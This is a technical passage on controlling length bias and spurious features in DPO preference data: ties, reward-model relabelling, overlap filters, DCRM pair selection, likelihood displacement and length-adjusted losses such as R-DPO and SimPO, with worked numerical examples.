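More generally, length gets no weight when its average gap equals the average quality difference times $\Sigma_{sc}/\Sigma_{cc}$, which is 0.3 here. $\Sigma_{sc}$ is the average product of the quality and length differences, and $\Sigma_{cc}$ is the average squared quality difference. If length differences rise in proportion to quality differences, a labeller who considered only quality would produce exactly this gap. A developer who then removed it by rebalancing would introduce a bias towards short answers.

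Moya and colleagues prove that a spurious feature "generically" gets some weight if it has a non-zero average difference or correlates with core features. The unbiased labeller is an important exception, because the effects of the average difference and the correlation then cancel. Correlation between length and quality is harmful only when the average length gap does not match it, which can happen when labels are biased or pairs are filtered. The approximation also assumes small margins, but the average margin in the first example is 1.2, so the formula predicts the direction of a bias better than its size.

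Moya and colleagues also show that collecting more pairs from the same source does not reduce the bias. The average differences and correlations are properties of the source, so a larger dataset only gives a more precise estimate of the same biased weights. The developer has to change the mix of pairs instead.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features. Either response is equally likely to be labelled as chosen, so the average difference between chosen and rejected responses is zero, and ties do not push the model towards long or short responses. But the squared length differences still increase the length entry of $\Sigma$, so any preference for length increases the loss more.

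The table extends the example to three average length gaps. The ties have the same average squared length gap as the ordinary pairs, and the weights are in units of $2/\beta$.

| Average gap in ordinary pairs | Weight on length, no ties | One tie per ordinary pair | Four ties per ordinary pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.37 | −0.16 | −0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | +0.61 | +0.27 | +0.10 |

Ties weaken a preference for short answers as well as one for long answers, and they have no effect on the unbiased dataset, so a developer does not need to know the direction of the bias. As the number of ties grows, the weight on quality approaches 0.5 in all three cases, which is the weight it would have if length were not a feature. The effect of a tie depends on the square of its length difference, so one tie with twice the length difference has the same effect as four ordinary ties, as long as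 the margins stay small.

Moya and colleagues prove that ties reduce spurious weights in their simplified model without harming what it learns about core features. They also report that ties made large language models rely less on spurious features without reducing accuracy on data like the training data.

For an ordinary pair, the gradient with respect to the weight on length is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,G$, where $G$ is the length gap. This gradient is zero when the two answers are equally long, so such a pair gives no direct signal about length and leaves any existing preference for long answers unchanged.

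For a tie whose responses differ in length by $G$, averaging the gradient over the two possible labels gives

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) G, \qquad m = \beta\,\theta_{\text{len}}\,G$$

where $\theta_{\text{len}}$ is the weight on length. This gradient always has the same sign as $\theta_{\text{len}}$, so each step of gradient descent moves the weight towards zero. Suppose the longer response in a tie has an advantage of 0.5 in implicit reward. When the random label favours the longer response, the pair's weight in the update is 0.38, and when it favours the shorter one, the weight is 0.62. The difference corrects the bias.

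Equal-length pairs can thus avoid teaching a length preference, and ties between responses of unequal length can undo one. Both are useful to a developer who keeps some ordinary pairs with length gaps, such as the reasoning pairs that the Olmo team left uncapped. A real language model has no separate weight for length, so an equal-length pair could still affect the model's length preference through a related feature, such as a more detailed style.

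### Ties made from responses to other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) creates ties for a reward model by reusing responses to other prompts instead of rewriting any. If the prompt is about baking bread, an answer about bread beats an answer about tax law, however long either one is. Two off-topic answers, such as one about tax law and one about chess, count as a tie.

The original data contained 700,000 pairs, and the chosen response was longer in about 60% of them. One reward model was trained on this data and a second on an enlarged set of 2.4 million examples. New examples were added only if the first model had judged them badly. In the enlarged set, long and short responses won about equally often.

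Gemma-2-9b-it then generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. Each of the two reward models ranked the responses, and its best and worst became a preference pair for DPO. The table shows how the resulting models did on AlpacaEval 2, including a version without the ties.

| Training of the reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
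| Original pairs | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| Plus off-topic pairs and ties | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| Plus off-topic pairs only | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

Better labels made the answers 29% shorter, even though all three runs used the same DPO loss. This is strong evidence that a reward model passes its biases to the final model through the pairs it selects. However, the new reward model's accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

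The ties contributed almost nothing to these results, probably because the pairs that matched an on-topic answer with an off-topic one had already balanced the lengths. The experiment is weak evidence against tie training in DPO, because its ties paired two irrelevant answers, which is a much less natural comparison than two good answers of different lengths.

### Choosing which ties to use

Generating and training on ties takes extra computation, and some ties are far more useful than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) train a model with DPO on ordinary pairs. They then apply a known transformation to chosen responses from those pairs, changing only the spurious features. Each original response and its transformed version form a candidate tie.

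Their simpler selection rule ranks candidates by the absolute size of the margin $m$ the trained model gives them. A tie with a margin of zero has no effect, because the model already scores the two responses equally. A tie's effect is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$ times the difference in spurious features between its responses. For the same difference, a tie with a margin of 2 therefore has about 15 times the effect of one with a margin of 0.1. Computing margins requires only the response probabilities, with no further training.

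The second rule estimates each tie's influence, meaning how much training on it would reduce the model's overall reliance on spurious features. The estimate also accounts for the direction in which the tie pushes the model and how the rest of the DPO loss responds. Training on some ties increases that reliance, and ranking by margin alone cannot identify them. Estimating influence takes more compute because it requires gradients and an approximation of the loss's curvature. To measure reliance in a real language model, Moya, Matlia and colleagues average the squared margin over a separate set of ties. The result is zero if the model favours neither response in any of them.

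In tests on simple log-linear models, neural networks and large language models, both rules reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as random selection did, while using fewer ties. Using fewer ties reduces the amount of training, but the developer still has to generate and score every candidate.

### Finding style-only pairs in existing data

Some datasets already contain near-ties. *Style-Debiased DPO* finds them automatically in the knowledge-training pairs described earlier, where the preferred response is a reference answer in a fixed template and the rejected one is the model's own free-form answer. About two-thirds of the rejected responses were factually correct, so those pairs differed mainly in style.

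A judge model scores from 0 to 1 how closely the rejected response agrees with the chosen one on the facts. For questions with several valid answers, such as why a character did something, the judge also receives the source document. A pair that scores at least 0.5 counts as style-only.

The method does not give these pairs random labels. It reverses their labels, so that the model's own correct answer becomes the chosen one, and multiplies their loss by

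$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs with a real factual difference. Suppose that 100 out of 300 pairs have such a difference. Then $p$ is one-third and $w$ is one-half. The 100 ordinary pairs push the model towards the template style, and the 200 reversed pairs push it away with half the strength each, so the two cancel. Simply deleting the style-only pairs would leave the push from the other 100 in place.

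The resulting model reached an overall accuracy of 0.982 on AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time. The method also improved accuracy on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, but standard DPO with the same reference answers did not.

The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. As the model learns the facts, the margins of the ordinary pairs grow and their weight in each update falls, so the reversed pairs start to outweigh them. If factual learning adds 2 to the margin, the weight of the ordinary pairs drops from 0.5 to 0.12. The reversed pairs have no factual difference to learn, so their weight stays at 0.5 until the model's style changes. In this example, the two groups balance again only once the model prefers the free-form style by a margin of 1.

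This may partly explain the method's very long answers, described earlier. The end marker also caused a problem, because the reversed pairs made the endings of the template answers less likely. The model repeated itself endlessly until the marker was left out of the loss.

### Errors in the rewrite

All of these methods depend on a rewriter or judge that can separate content from style. An example from Bharadwaj and colleagues shows how difficult this is. The original sentence lists three benefits of exercise: a healthier heart, stronger muscles and less stress. The longer rewrite adds a recommended 30 minutes a day, mentions resistance training and cortisol, and uses much more technical language. Someone who prefers one version may be reacting to the information or the jargon instead of the length.

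The effect of such errors depends on how the developer labels the rewrites. In CLAIR, GPT-4 Turbo's style appears only in the chosen responses, so DPO can train the model to imitate it. In the training pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, GPT-4o's style appears only in the rejected responses, so a reward model can learn to penalise it. Random labels prevent both problems, because a rewritten response is as likely to be chosen as rejected.

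Ties are more vulnerable to missing content. If a shorter version omits a necessary step of a proof, a random label trains the model to treat the step as unimportant. Selecting ties by margin could make this worse, because a good model will score the complete proof much higher, giving the faulty tie a large margin and a high rank. Developers who select ties this way should therefore check the highest-ranked ones most carefully.

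RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), a protocol that Reber and colleagues published in 2025, reduces the effect of the rewriter's own style by rewriting twice. Bharadwaj and colleagues used it to measure bias in their reward models. In the test for length bias, GPT-4o lengthens a response and then shortens the result. The test compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original. GPT-4o wrote both, so stylistic features it adds to every rewrite should largely cancel out. A fact lost in the first rewrite is missing from both.

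RATE cannot correct errors that affect only one of the two versions. If GPT-4o adds a fact when it lengthens a response and removes it when it shortens the text again, the two versions still differ in content. Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting only for measurement and rewrote their training examples once. A developer could build ties from double rewrites, but this would require a second model call for each tie, and the developer would still need to check that both versions contain the same information.

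## Filtering pairs by how much text they share

An overlap filter keeps or drops a pair based on how much text its two responses share. Like rewriting, this can produce pairs that differ mainly in the wanted property, but it requires no new text.

### Three measures of overlap

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that appear in both responses divided by the number that appear in either. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of words,

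$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Levenshtein distance, also called edit distance, is the smallest number of characters, words or tokens that must be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn one text into the other. Embedding similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the vectors that a neural network produces for the two texts.

The table compares two sentences with "The capital of Australia is Canberra".

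| Sentence | Distinct words shared | Jaccard similarity | Word edits | Agrees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | 5 of 7 | 0.71 | 1 | No |
| Canberra is the Australian capital | 4 of 7 | 0.57 | 6 | Yes |

Jaccard similarity and edit distance both rank the false sentence as closer to the original than the true paraphrase. They measure wording, not substance.

Jaccard similarity also ignores word order and repetition. An answer pasted three times in a row has a similarity of 1 to the original, so a high score does not rule out a large length gap. Edit distance is sensitive to order, but it counts a moved paragraph as many edits and tends to grow with the length of the texts. It is never smaller than the difference in length, so capping token edits also caps the length difference. Embedding similarity handles paraphrase better, but two sentences on the same subject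 can have similar vectors even when they contradict each other.

### Minimum and maximum overlap

A minimum overlap removes pairs whose responses have little in common. If one response is a numbered list and the other a story, DPO can lower its loss by learning to prefer one format. A maximum overlap removes near-copies, whose labels may depend on a trivial difference. A developer can apply both limits and keep the pairs in between.

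Requiring a minimum overlap does not prevent length bias, because a revision that only adds a sentence still has high overlap with the original. Such revisions may be common in CLAIR. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured the overlap in CLAIR and in three comparison datasets.

| Pairs | Jaccard similarity (tokens) | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43.11% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | 39.06% | 1,258 |
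| Off-policy judge | 18.05% | 1,203 |
| Stronger preferred | 24.35% | 1,607 |

The Jaccard similarity of CLAIR pairs is only four percentage points higher than that of the on-policy pairs. Two samples from one model already share much of their wording without any rewriting. The off-policy pairs share the fewest tokens, yet their edit distance is lower than that of the on-policy pairs, probably because their responses are shorter. Dividing edit distance by response length would therefore allow a fairer comparison between datasets.

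### DCRM

Overlap is useful only if the remaining difference is one the model should learn. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, therefore divide the difference in quality by the difference in text. Their score, the distance-calibrated reward margin, is

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is a reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, and $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance between the two responses in tokens. The probability distance $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses.

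Suppose two pairs both have a reward margin of 0.04, which makes the numerator 0.01. If one pair has an edit distance of 100 and a probability distance of 9, its DCRM is 0.01/110, or about $9 \times 10^{-5}$. If the other has distances of 400 and 99, its DCRM is $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

Huang and Goyal used prompts from UltraFeedback to build three types of dataset:

- Same source, reward-model labels: one model writes five responses, and the reward model's favourite and least favourite become the pair.
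- Different sources, reward-model labels: Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B write one response each, and the reward model picks the better one.
- Different sources, fixed labels: the responses are the same as in the second type, but Gemma's is always the chosen one.

They then trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with DPO on each dataset. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 12.6% before training.

| Source of responses | Labels | Edit distance | Probability distance | DCRM (×10⁻⁵) | Win rate after DPO |
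|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 itself | Reward model | 427 | 32 | 4.54 | 22.4% |
| Gemma | Reward model | 370 | 92 | 2.87 | 15.9% |
| Mistral | Reward model | 526 | 159 | 1.59 | 15.5% |
| Gemma and Mistral | Reward model | 542 | 226 | 1.13 | 14.1% |
| Gemma and Mistral | Fixed | 542 | 226 | 0.43 | 13.3% |

For this model, the order by DCRM matched the order by win rate exactly. The match was looser for LLaMA-3.2-1B, which did better with Gemma's responses than with its own (24.6% against 22.8%), although Gemma's had less than half the DCRM.

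Across a larger set of training runs, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate, so it accounts for about a third of the variation. Its components had slightly weaker correlations on their own, at −0.51 for edit distance, −0.55 for probability distance and 0.43 for the reward margin. DCRM's correlation was 0.49 on Arena-Hard and 0.20 on MT-Bench, which tests conversations of several turns. These correlations do not establish that smaller distances cause better training, because the datasets with the highest DCRM also contain the model's own responses, which may be better training data for other reasons.

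The fixed labels did badly partly because Gemma and Mistral write in different styles. After training on these labels, LLaMA-2 used far more emojis, and its raw win rate fell from 10.4% to 9.0%. Geng and colleagues had good results with fixed labels, but their two models came from the same family and may have had more similar styles.

### Selecting pairs by DCRM

Huang and Goyal also use DCRM to choose pairs. Given several responses to a prompt, they compute it for every possible pair and keep the pair that scores highest. The usual method pairs the highest-reward response with the lowest-reward one, however different their wording.

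| Model and source of responses | Usual method | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, own responses | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| LLaMA-2, Mistral | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| LLaMA-2, Gemma and Mistral | 16.2% | 16.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2, own responses | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2, Mistral | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2, Gemma and Mistral | 21.7% | 24.5% |

The gains in length-controlled win rate are modest but fairly consistent. When Huang and Goyal chose the pairs with the smallest distances and ignored the reward margin, LLaMA-2 trained on its own responses reached a win rate of only 14.8%, so selecting for overlap alone removes most of what makes a pair useful. Dropping edit distance from the formula raised the win rate to 24.0% but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 16.1% to 14.6%.

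DCRM selection does not reliably control length. Since edit distance is at least as large as the length difference, the score favours pairs of similar length, but it does not account for which response is longer. Across nine comparisons on three models, DCRM selection changed the average answer length by −65 to +100 characters, with increases in five. If the reward model favours long responses, that bias also enters the selection through the numerator.

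### Likelihood displacement in similar pairs

The main objection to high overlap is that very similar pairs can cause likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of the chosen response. Pal and colleagues (2024) suggested that a small edit distance between the responses was a cause. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general explanation, which the Canberra pair illustrates.

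If the chosen response is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the rejected one ends in "Sydney" instead, the first five words have the same probability in both, so they cancel out of the margin. Only the last word provides a training signal, and the loss does not keep the probability of the shared words from changing.

A language model predicts the next word by comparing a hidden vector $h$, which represents the text so far, with a vector $W_z$ for each word $z$ in its vocabulary. A larger inner product $h \cdot W_z$ makes the word more probable. If each city name is a single token,

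$$\log \pi(\text{Canberra}) - \log \pi(\text{Sydney}) = h \cdot (W_{\text{Canberra}} - W_{\text{Sydney}})$$

DPO increases this quantity by moving $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{Canberra}} - W_{\text{Sydney}}$. Anything the two word vectors have in common cancels out. The word whose vector aligns best with this difference gains the most, and it may not be Canberra.

Suppose word vectors have two coordinates, one for being an Australian city and one for being a capital. Canberra is (1, 1), Sydney is (1, 0) and Ottawa is (0, 1.5). The difference between Canberra and Sydney is (0, 1), so each step raises Ottawa's score 1.5 times as much as Canberra's. The table shows how the three probabilities change over these steps when $\beta = 0.1$.

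| Margin | Loss | Canberra | Sydney | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 80% | 4% | 16% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 65% | 0.4% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 41% | 0.04% | 59% |

The loss falls throughout, but the model ends up assigning more probability to a wrong answer that appears in neither response than to Canberra. If the rejected word were unrelated to Canberra, with the vector (0, 0), the difference would be (1, 1) and Canberra would gain most. The example changes only the hidden vector. Real training also changes the word vectors, which pushes Canberra's probability up, so displacement depends on which effect is stronger.

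Displacement can be harmless. If the probability goes to "Canberra is the Australian capital", the model still gives the right answer. Razin and colleagues call this benign, and call displacement catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

### Experiments on displacement

Razin and colleagues first trained models on one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as lower-case "yes" gained that probability. A large fall in the preferred answer's probability is therefore not, on its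 own, evidence of harm.

For longer responses, they derived a similarity measure from the model's hidden vectors, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h_k^{+},\; \sum_k h_k^{-} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h_k^{+} \Big\|^2$$

The sums run over the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response ($h^+$) and the rejected one ($h^-$). A higher score predicts more displacement. In the Canberra pair, the model predicts every word from the same context in both responses, so the two sums are identical and the score is zero, the highest possible when the sums have the same magnitude.

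To test CHES, Razin and colleagues ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by score and trained models separately on five sets of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. The probability of the chosen responses rose in the lowest-scoring set and fell further as the scores in a set increased. Neither edit distance nor the similarity of the final hidden vectors predicted displacement, which weakens the case against overlap filters, since they use similar measures. But the responses in UltraFeedback come from different models, so the result may not apply to rewrites that change a few words.

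Length may explain part of CHES's success. If every hidden vector were the same vector of length one, the score would be

$$|y_w|\,|y_l| - |y_w|^2 = -\,|y_w|\,G$$

where $G$ is the length gap. A pair with 90 chosen and 60 rejected tokens would score −2,700, and the same pair with its labels swapped would score +1,800. Real hidden vectors differ, but nearly all of their inner products are positive, and Razin and colleagues found that high-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses. Removing them would leave a dataset in which the chosen response is longer even more often. To avoid this, they filtered with a length-normalised version.

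They tested that filter on refusals. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, with refusals preferred to compliance. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO was supposed to make the models refuse more often, but Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised scores prevented the fall. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made the refusal rate drop again.

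This is the best evidence that similarity matters separately from length, although the filter is expensive. It mostly removed pairs in which both responses refused or both complied, so a developer could get much of the benefit by pairing a refusal with a non-refusal.

This risk should be smaller for the ties described earlier, because their labels are random and the opposing updates should largely cancel out as long as the model treats the two responses alike.

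### Remedies in the loss

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which penalises the model when the chosen response becomes less probable than under the reference model. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, give its loss for one pair as

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\hat r(y_w))\big)$$

In the example from the first section where both responses became less probable, their implicit rewards were −0.5 and −2.0 and the DPO loss was 0.20. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty is 2.5 and the loss rises to 1.31.

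Cho and colleagues argue that this does not fully solve the problem, because the model can still lower the loss by making the rejected response less and less probable. The Canberra example supports their argument, since with $\lambda = 5$ the loss is lowest when the probability of Canberra has fallen from 70% to about 59%. The penalty therefore limits the displacement but does not prevent it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) reports that in a synthetic test with unevenly sampled preferences, DPO-Positive ranked the best of three responses last, as standard DPO did.

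Another remedy adds a supervised fine-tuning term, $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w)$, which directly rewards making the chosen response more probable. Cho and colleagues find it sensitive to $\alpha$. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the added term pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, so training becomes mostly imitation of the chosen responses. A very small $\alpha$ does not fix the original problem. In the refusal experiment, this term also prevented the drop, but filtering by CHES raised refusal rates more.

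Bounded-DPO limits how much the model can gain by suppressing the rejected response. If the loss falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least a fixed fraction of its original probability. *DPO-Shift* (2025) has a similar aim and multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number between 0 and 1.

### Later evidence

Papers from 2026 confirm that the chosen response often becomes less probable during DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this in Pythia-410M on the Helpful and Harmless data. *ACPO* (2026) reports that the chosen response's implicit reward in a vision-language model rose briefly and then declined, much as Canberra's probability does in the example. But the reward ended near +2, so the chosen response was still more probable than under the reference model. This is not displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition, which compares the end of training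 with the start.

A supervised term seems to keep the chosen response's reward near zero. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used one, and the chosen reward stayed within 0.08 of zero while the rejected reward fell to −14.2. The paper included no run without the term, so the term's effect is uncertain.

The evidence that similarity within a pair causes displacement is weaker. DPO-Shift gives the same explanation, but *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that different pairs interfere with each other. In its experiments, a training step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one. With many pairs, an update for one also changed the probabilities of related responses in others. Both may contribute, since Razin and colleagues also found in their analysis that additional pairs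 can make displacement worse.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results also suggest that wording overlap is not the only cause of displacement. On all four of their datasets, including the two with little overlap, implicit rewards on held-out pairs under DPO were high early in training and low later. Displacement may still help explain why the CLAIR pairs worked much better with APO-zero, which explicitly raises the chosen response's probability.

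In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing similar pairs improves DPO. They counted a pair as similar if the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses differed by at most 3. Training without these pairs changed the length-controlled win rates of four models by −0.3 to +0.3 percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that this difference in log-probability is an imperfect guide to which pairs are ambiguous.

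Their filter removes pairs with a small probability distance, whereas DCRM favours them. The filter could also work against length control, because longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities. Pairs with nearly equal log-probabilities therefore often have similar lengths, and removing them leaves a larger share of pairs with big length gaps.

### Length limits, rewrites and overlap filters together

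A developer can combine the three controls by capping the length difference, rewriting the pairs that exceed the cap and then filtering by overlap. The table shows these steps applied to an invented batch of 1,000 labelled pairs.

| Step | Pairs entering | Lost | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the length difference and ratio | 1,000 | 0 | 600 pass, 400 go to rewriting |
| Rewrite the longer response and measure its length again | 400 | 40 | 360 |
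| Check that the rewrite kept the content | 360 | 50 | 310 |
| Label the rewritten pairs again | 310 | 90 | 220 |
| Combine with the 600 and apply a minimum overlap | 820 | 70 | 750 |
| Apply a maximum overlap | 750 | 30 | 720 |

The old label applied to the original responses, so each rewritten pair needs a new one. A judge compares the two responses twice, once in each order, without seeing the old label. In this batch, the judge picks the old winner in 220 pairs, picks the old loser in 35 and finds no consistent winner in 55. A reversal could mean that length decided the original comparison or that the rewrite removed something important, so the developer drops those 35 pairs or has a person check them. Some of the 55 pairs without a consistent winner could serve as ties if both responses are good.

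The overlap filter comes last because rewriting changes how much text the responses share. A minimum Jaccard similarity of 0.2 might suit pairs from a single model but would probably remove about half of a dataset like the off-policy one above, where the average was 0.18. The developer should read the pairs with the most overlap before applying a maximum, because a one-word correction such as Canberra for Sydney may be what the model needs to learn. If the chosen responses lose probability during a trial run, a lower maximum or adding a supervised term to the loss may help.

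The developer should then measure the signed length gap again, because none of these steps ensures that longer and shorter responses win equally often. The developer can adjust this balance by choosing the target length for rewritten responses. If the chosen responses in the 600 unchanged pairs are 12 tokens longer than the rejected ones on average, making the chosen responses in the 220 rewritten pairs about 33 tokens shorter than the rejected ones would bring the overall average gap close to zero before the overlap filter is applied.

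No published study appears to have tested a length limit, rewriting and an overlap filter together and removed each in turn. *Olmo 3* combines a length limit with pairs chosen for a large contrast in quality, which may reduce overlap. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trains models to extract matching or conflicting statements from two narratives. Many of its rejected responses replace a correct item with a plausible wrong one, which keeps the number of items the same and makes length less informative. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) removes groups of controls in turn, with three training runs for each version, but its controls are for properties such as repetition and the number of claims in each response. Testing every combination of the three controls would take eight versions of the dataset, each with the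 same number of pairs so that the amount of data does not affect the comparison.

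## Correcting for length in the loss instead of the data

A developer can also leave the preference pairs as they are and change the loss. This keeps every prompt in the dataset and requires no rewriting or relabelling. R-DPO and BA-DPO add a term for length to the margin. Length-normalised DPO, SimPO, SamPO and LD-DPO change how the loss adds up the log-probabilities of a response's tokens.

### R-DPO: a length term in the margin

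Park and colleagues derived R-DPO (regularised DPO) by subtracting a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The remaining steps are the same as for standard DPO. The best model is the reference model with each response reweighted by $e^{(r-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$, and solving for the reward gives

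$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) + \alpha|y|.$$

In the difference between two rewards, $Z(x)$ cancels and the length terms leave $\alpha$ times the length gap $G$. With $m$ for the ordinary DPO margin, the loss for one pair is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m + \alpha G).$$

If the chosen response is much longer, the added term $\alpha G$ is large, so the model can fit the label with a small margin and learns little from the pair. If the chosen response is shorter, $\alpha G$ is negative and the model needs a larger margin. The table shows each pair's weight in the first update, $\sigma(-\alpha G)$, for $\alpha = 0.01$.

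| Length gap (tokens) | Standard DPO | R-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −300 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| −100 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +100 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| +300 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

R-DPO can also create a bias. Suppose the two responses in every pair differ by 100 tokens and the longer one wins half the time. Standard DPO then doesn't push length either way overall, but R-DPO with $\alpha = 0.01$ pushes towards short answers, because it gives pairs won by the shorter response almost three times the weight of pairs won by the longer one. At this $\alpha$, the two kinds of pair balance only if the longer response wins 73% of the time. If it wins 60%, which is typical of the datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, $\alpha$ should be about 0.004 to balance them.

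When gaps vary in size, the initial push is close to zero when $\alpha \approx 2\,\mathbb{E}[G]/\mathbb{E}[G^2]$. The rough figures from earlier give an $\alpha$ of about 0.0007 for the Helpful and Harmless data (HH) and 0.014 for TL;DR, so a suitable value depends heavily on the dataset. The formula also treats every link between length and winning as bias, so it overcorrects if some of the longer responses deserved to win.

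### R-DPO on dialogue and summaries

Park and colleagues tested R-DPO in the setting where they had found length exploitation. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 on HH and 0.05 on TL;DR, the models' answers were still slightly longer than the SFT model's, but the models no longer wrote answers far longer than any in the data.

GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with the chosen responses in the dataset. At the same $\beta$, the length term raised the win rate slightly on HH and lowered it slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. This is still encouraging, since GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and R-DPO's answers were much shorter.

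The gains were larger between runs with similar answer lengths. R-DPO models with a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those from standard DPO with $\beta = 0.5$, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on TL;DR. These gains can't be attributed to the length term alone, because the runs also differ in $\beta$, and a large $\beta$ keeps a model close to its starting point and leaves it less room to improve. The comparison does show that R-DPO lets a developer use a small $\beta$ without getting much longer answers.

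On HH, the R-DPO run kept improving after standard DPO had peaked. After two epochs, the R-DPO model had a higher win rate than the standard DPO model, its answers were little more than half as long, and its KL divergence from the reference model was less than 40% as large.

The strength of the penalty in this run is uncertain. Park and colleagues give $\alpha$ as 0.1, ten times the largest value in their main HH comparison. At that setting, a pair whose chosen response is 50 tokens longer would start with a weight of 0.007, so the model would learn almost nothing from it.

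### Averaging over tokens: length-normalised DPO and SimPO

Length-normalised DPO, introduced earlier, averages a response's token log-ratios instead of adding them up, so the margin is

$$m_{\text{norm}} = \beta\,\big(\bar d_w - \bar d_l\big),$$

where $\bar d_w$ and $\bar d_l$ are the averages for the chosen and rejected responses. Each token's share is $\beta/|y|$, so a token in a 60-token response has 1.5 times the influence of one in a 90-token response.

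SimPO (simple preference optimisation), which Meng and colleagues proposed in 2024, also averages over tokens, but it drops the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the target margin by which the chosen response should outscore the rejected one. Leaving out the reference model saves memory and computation, but the loss no longer measures change from a fixed starting point. In the example pair from the first section, the chosen response has a log-probability of −120 over 90 tokens and the rejected one −80 over 60. Both average −1.33 per token, so SimPO gives them equal scores at the start, even though the rejected response is far more probable as a whole.

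### Equal numbers of tokens: SamPO and LD-DPO

SamPO, the loss by Lu and colleagues, keeps the sum but gives both responses the same number of terms. If $k$ is the length of the shorter response, SamPO uses all its tokens and a random sample of $k$ tokens from the longer one. The average margin over many samples is

$$\mathbb{E}[m_{\text{SamPO}}] = \beta\,k\,\big(\bar d_w - \bar d_l\big).$$

This is the length-normalised margin multiplied by $k$, so pairs of long responses still have larger margins than pairs of short ones.

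LD-DPO (length-desensitised DPO), by Liu and colleagues, uses every token but discounts those beyond the length of the shorter response. If the reference model's probabilities are discounted in the same way, the implicit reward is

$$\hat r_{\text{LD}}(y) = \beta\left(\sum_{t=1}^{k} d_t + \kappa\sum_{t=k+1}^{|y|} d_t\right), \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1.$$

Liu and colleagues write the discount factor $\kappa$ as $\alpha$, which is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in R-DPO. The loss is standard DPO when $\kappa = 1$. Setting $\kappa = 0$ removes the excess tokens from the loss, which gives the same margin as POET's truncation of the longer response.

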